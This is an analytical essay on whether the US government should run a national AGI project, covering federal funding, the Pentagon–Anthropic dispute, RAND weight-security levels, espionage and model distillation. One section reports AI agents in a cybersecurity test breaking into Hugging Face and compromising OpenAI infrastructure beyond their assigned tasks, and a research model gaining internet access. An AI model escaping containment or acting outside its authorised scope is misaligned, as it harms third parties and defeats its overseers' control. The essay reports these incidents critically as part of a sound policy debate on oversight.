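Federal funding can be unsteady. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House made this pledge in July 2026, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who left a government-funded center for Microsoft, complains that budget swings of 8% make government an unreliable partner and drive away staff. Private investment in AI is also volatile, but a lab can at least look for new investors.

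The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence on how the government handles instructions. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's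 chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms is also free to go elsewhere. But instead of winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels", as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, puts it, the department used a rarely invoked security law. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's cooperation, so officials were treating the same software as both essential and too risky to keep. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also contradicted itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while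 forbidding other contractors to use it.

The quarrel also hurt other parts of the government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model by June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that civilian agencies also wanted Mythos, but the White House had given them no guidance on whether they could use it.

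The courts have not settled the matter. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels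 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The request was still pending in late November.

The Pentagon replaced Claude faster than one might expect. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The rest took longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems, according to a BBC story summarized by the Korean site iNews24, but by early October the department had stopped using it.

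Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. He could correct it because OpenAI, Google and xAI were selling alternatives, which would not exist after a merger.

Aschenbrenner's defenders could reply that a lab under government command could not refuse the government's terms, so such a quarrel would never start. But its researchers could still resign. The clearinghouse's docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, its direct competitors. Hegseth's three-day ultimatum might have led some of a merged lab's best people to quit.

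### Should the government build its own?

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy center at Vanderbilt University, argues instead that outsourcing makes government incompetent, because agencies lose knowledge and skilled people until they can no longer judge what they are buying. The paper recommends publicly owned computing, data and models, built by "mission-driven" staff who would cost less than contractors. These employees could also assess private products, and the government would have a fallback if a supplier withheld its services over a political disagreement.

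Lockwood went through the paper line by line and disliked most of it. He calls the idea of affordable AI staff absurd, since skilled people will leave unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a good workplace. Building a parallel set of frontier models would be "really expensive, even by government standards". He also says that the Energy Department's supercomputing program already works well by relying on contractors. (As a former Microsoft employee he is not a neutral judge, but he has worked on both sides.)

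Lockwood has the stronger argument about cost. At the scale of spending in the last section, a second frontier lab would cost many times what Congress has been willing to give CAISI. His argument about dependence is weaker. Writing before the Anthropic dispute, he asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld an important product over a policy difference, and could not imagine a successful one doing so. Anthropic did not withdraw Claude, but it refused to supply it on the government's terms, which is close to the danger described in the Vanderbilt paper.

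Part of the Vanderbilt case survives his criticism. The government can employ people who can evaluate frontier models even if it doesn't train any, and Lockwood himself lists safety and security among the areas where the government has a special interest. The British institute works roughly this way, with in-house expertise but no frontier lab.

### If AI does the work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. That would help The Project with ordinary engineering, though someone would still have to choose the experiments and notice when an agent's results were wrong.

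The government would also have to get the AI to its staff. An anonymous official told Vincent that, by his own estimate, he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, where he could not build agents or connect a model to his email. If his experience is typical, AI is widening the gap between federal employees and the labs' staff, and the government's talent shortage is now partly a problem of buying and installing software. The labs can also use their best models internally before anyone else has them. A state-run lab that took over those models would close this gap, but one built from scratch would start behind and stay dependent on the companies it was meant to replace.

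The table sets the objection's three parts against the three forms of government involvement.

| Form | Talent | Buying | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run lab | Strong: pay caps, ethics rules and citizenship rules cover every researcher | Strong, unless Congress grants broad exemptions | Strong: officials make the daily decisions |
| Contractor model | Moderate: companies set pay, but clearances could exclude staff, and government needs expert supervisors | Moderate: companies buy the chips, but the money depends on Congress | Moderate to strong: approvals, changes of direction and disputes over terms |
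| Assisted private labs | Weak to moderate: government needs good testers and security staff, which Britain has found | Weak: companies spend their own money | Weak, except where a lab must wait for government approval |

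## Does security require government control, and would that be safer?

Aschenbrenner's best reply to the incompetence objection is that a badly run government project might still be better than a brilliant private lab if China could simply steal the lab's work. He makes this case most fully in *Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

### Why theft could matter more than speed

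A rival that copies a model's weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and can ignore any safeguards the lab added. The labs also have what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training work. In 2024, he thought these could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

Aschenbrenner expects intelligence agencies to make AI labs their top priority once they understand what AGI means, and these agencies have broken into much harder targets than startups. He thinks the labs will not prepare well enough, because security slows research and a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to its competitors. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that getting the risk below 10% would take, "more or less, a government project." The government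 can vet employees, imprison leakers, guard buildings and call on the National Security Agency (NSA).

The last step in the argument is that safety depends on security. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, the US would lose its lead, and with it the time to delay a training run while researchers checked a worrying result. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months leaves none.

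This argument can hold even if the government manages the project badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US leads by 12 months and a theft would wipe out the lead. If unprotected labs have an 80% chance of losing their weights, they keep 2.4 months of lead on average. A government project with a 10% chance of theft would keep 2.7 months on average, even if bad management delayed it by nine months.

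But suppose government help could cut the private labs' risk to 25%. They would keep nine months of their lead on average, and the government project would beat them only if bad management delayed it by less than two months. With a shorter lead, that two-month margin would shrink in proportion. So the argument depends heavily on how secure private labs could become with help.

### What it would take to protect the weights

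RAND (2024) interviewed just over 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five security levels that most people in the field now use.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
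| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The study concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024. SL5 would require keeping the weights behind eight independent layers of security and, except when serving users, on a completely isolated network. Achieving this would "likely require assistance from the national security community." Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached even SL3.

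RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, The Project would lose its weights to such an operation, just as a private lab would.

The labs have improved since then, but none is publicly known to have reached SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but it did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 available to American labs within three years. The first revision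 of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier lab's weights. The best-documented theft is a smaller one by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took documents about the company's AI supercomputers while he worked with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him of economic espionage for it in January 2026.

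In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the aim is to capture a model's outputs and understand how it reasons.

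Isolating the weights would not stop distillation, because the attackers get the models' outputs as customers. The Project could stop selling access to its best models, but it would lose the revenue that pays for much of the computing. The distillation campaigns might suggest that these firms don't have the weights, since a firm that did would have less need to copy the outputs. That is weak evidence, because an intelligence agency might have stolen the weights and not shared them with the firms.

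### The Gladstone investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* is the most alarming public account of lab security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had earlier written a report on AI risk for the State Department, published it in April 2025 after interviewing more than 100 specialists. These included lab researchers, former special forces operators and people who had run hacking operations for governments. The Harrises concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs.

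A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises about two security flaws that together would have let an employee steal the company's most valuable model weights undetected. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. The Harrises also toured a data center with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. A fairly cheap fix would block the attack.

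The Harrises' findings about supply chains are easier to check. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controller chips that manage servers even when the servers are switched off. Anyone who tampered with those chips could gain deep access to a data center. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts. The Project would have to buy from the same suppliers at first, and the Harrises think moving production to the US or its allies would take years.

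The claims about espionage rest almost entirely on unnamed people, and the published version replaces many passages with asterisks. Lab insiders told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If true, this would settle much of the argument, but the report gives no lab, date or model. Former intelligence officers know what spies can do, so their suspicions deserve some weight. But they have also spent their careers looking for spies, which may make them quick to suspect spying, and outsiders cannot see the evidence behind "almost certainly."

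The same investigation supports the incompetence objection on management. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists, including some government insiders, doubted that the government could run the project well day to day. The Harrises would limit the government to supervising at a high level and closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They even recommend private background checks because the government's clearances take too long and miss useful information.

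### From help to control

There is good evidence that labs need government help. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires that the government cannot give enough help unless it is in charge, and the support for that premise is much weaker. The Defense Department already supervises classified work at roughly 10,000 private companies. It can require guards, clearances and isolated networks at Lockheed Martin without deciding how the company's engineers design a wing.

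Aschenbrenner could answer that competing labs will resist anything that slows them down. If they resist because no lab wants to be the first to accept a 10% slowdown, a rule that binds all of them would solve the problem without a merger. RAND has since studied how the government enforces security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and found that enforcement takes capable leadership, clear requirements, inspections and penalties. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint toward SL5 that would serve both government and industry.

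Security at this level would still bring some of the government's weaknesses into a private lab. Officials would help decide who could work there, and slow clearances would delay hiring even if the lab stayed in private hands. Researchers might have to work in sealed rooms and let the authorities monitor them. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such measures would slow safety research a lot, along with the lab's other work.

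One large project might also be easier to guard than several smaller ones. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives arguments for and against this. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably better access to the government's expertise. But it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, and it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at several separate labs.

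Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, but that China would also try harder. They are unsure which effect is larger. They expect centralization to help more against weaker thieves than against China. They lean against a single project, mostly because it would concentrate power, which is a separate objection.

The point about stronger attacks seems overstated. China would badly want the weights of any model close to superintelligence, whether they belonged to Anthropic or to the Energy Department. A merged project with the same total staff and computing power would also probably have fewer weak points than three labs that each use different software.

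Hadshar and Davidson's case therefore relies on the government protecting several labs well, and they say they are not experts on whether it could. If the labs' models are about equally good, a thief needs to steal from only one, so the protection is only as good as that of the least secure lab. The government has few people who know how to stop state hackers, and dividing them among three or four companies could leave each with too few.

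The government might also be unwilling to work with the labs. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a poor start to a relationship in which the company would have to show the government its worst security flaws. But if the government cannot work with three labs, it would probably also struggle to merge them.

### The government's own leaks

Aschenbrenner admits that the government's security record is imperfect. The closest precedent is Los Alamos, where the Army fenced in the scientists and censored their mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at 18, separately volunteered information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

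Fuchs and Hall stole ideas, which they could carry in their heads. AI labs have the same problem with algorithmic secrets, and the Harrises heard that researchers could pass on some of the most valuable ones in a ten-minute conversation. RAND has since found these secrets much harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and hardware can limit how fast data leaves the building. A closed project might therefore guard its weights better than Los Alamos guarded its designs, while guarding its ideas no better.

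In 2013 the NSA failed to stop Edward Snowden, a contractor, from copying an enormous number of classified files. The CIA's hacking unit is an even better comparison for The Project because it was small, secret and full of technical talent. An employee took many of its tools in 2016, and the CIA apparently learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them a year later. An internal review found that the unit had put building cyberweapons ahead of securing its own systems, the same fault that Aschenbrenner criticizes in the labs.

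Some of the government's worst breaches are weaker evidence about The Project's security. In 2015 officials discovered that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. That agency ran old systems connected to the internet, not an isolated cluster. But the records listed people's relatives, foreign contacts and debts, so they could still help China decide whom to pressure if some of those people joined The Project.

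A breach in July 2025 is more encouraging. Hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said the attack affected very few systems, and no classified information is known to have been lost. The most important secrets were kept on separate networks, which seems to have protected them.

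This record suggests the government is fairly good at isolating secrets from outside hackers and much worse at stopping trusted insiders. The Project would need a few hundred researchers who are used to talking freely about their work, and some of them would have joined reluctantly. The government can also teach a private lab to isolate its secrets, or require it to.

### Accidents inside the labs

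Theft is only one way to lose control of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for sharing AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* that the break-in had prompted calls for regulation and for other ways of testing frontier models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack and knew it was outside their assigned tasks. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he adds that there were several other such groups, at least one of which seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI allowed METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate only one of the incidents and gave it six days on site.

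A leading lab repeatedly failed to contain its own agents and then limited what outsiders could learn about the failures, which is evidence against the competence of private labs.

In August, however, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

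Aschenbrenner expected competing labs to find it hard to give up any of their lead, so the pauses are some evidence against his view. But they were short, they followed failures, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Stopping for months because of an ambiguous warning, before anything had gone wrong, would test a lab's restraint more.

A government project would probably have begun with the same researchers, models and testing software, so it would have had the same holes in its containment. It might have been better at reporting the problem and enforcing a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes what this would take, without saying whether centralization is a good idea. Either technical staff or leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models.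 Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. Anyone with safety concerns could raise them through a protected channel, and the dispute would have to be resolved.

The reporting system has some precedent. In 1959 the government set up a network for urgent intelligence called CRITIC, and within a year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Sending a warning quickly is easier than defining which capabilities warrant one, though. The paper says existing lab frameworks often define dangerous capabilities too vaguely, and that a government project would need a major research effort to do better. It also warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

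Congress could require most of these safeguards at private labs. Kokotajlo wants the government to intervene, but his two immediate proposals are much greater transparency and moving computing power away from the race to automate AI research, neither of which requires a merger.

Separate ownership also lets the government act as an outside judge. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because of that conflict. Officials running The Project would face a similar conflict. Forethought's note suggests that if the government had merged the labs to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

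### Who should be in command?

Aschenbrenner also argues in *The Project* that no chief executive should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. This reply does not depend on the government being competent. Few people would hand the nuclear arsenal to a private company because it had better engineers. If superintelligence is comparable, then an elected government could have the right to command it even if a lab would manage it better.

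This is a strong argument for government authority over weapons and over decisions that put the whole country at risk, but a weaker one for the government running the research. The Air Force commands its bombers without managing Boeing's factories, and a law could likewise let officials forbid a training run or control military use while the labs remained private. Aschenbrenner's own contractor model similarly separates command from employment.

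Government control would not automatically be legitimate, either. An essay in Lawfare points out that a secret project would concentrate power in a few hands. Aschenbrenner sees some of this danger and suggests requiring Senate confirmation for The Project's key officials.

Legitimate command also requires a minimum of competence. The Harrises heard repeatedly that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials learn, and that researchers who want to speak to the government often cannot. If an official who orders training to continue must rely on the lab's summary of an alignment test, the lab has effectively made the decision.
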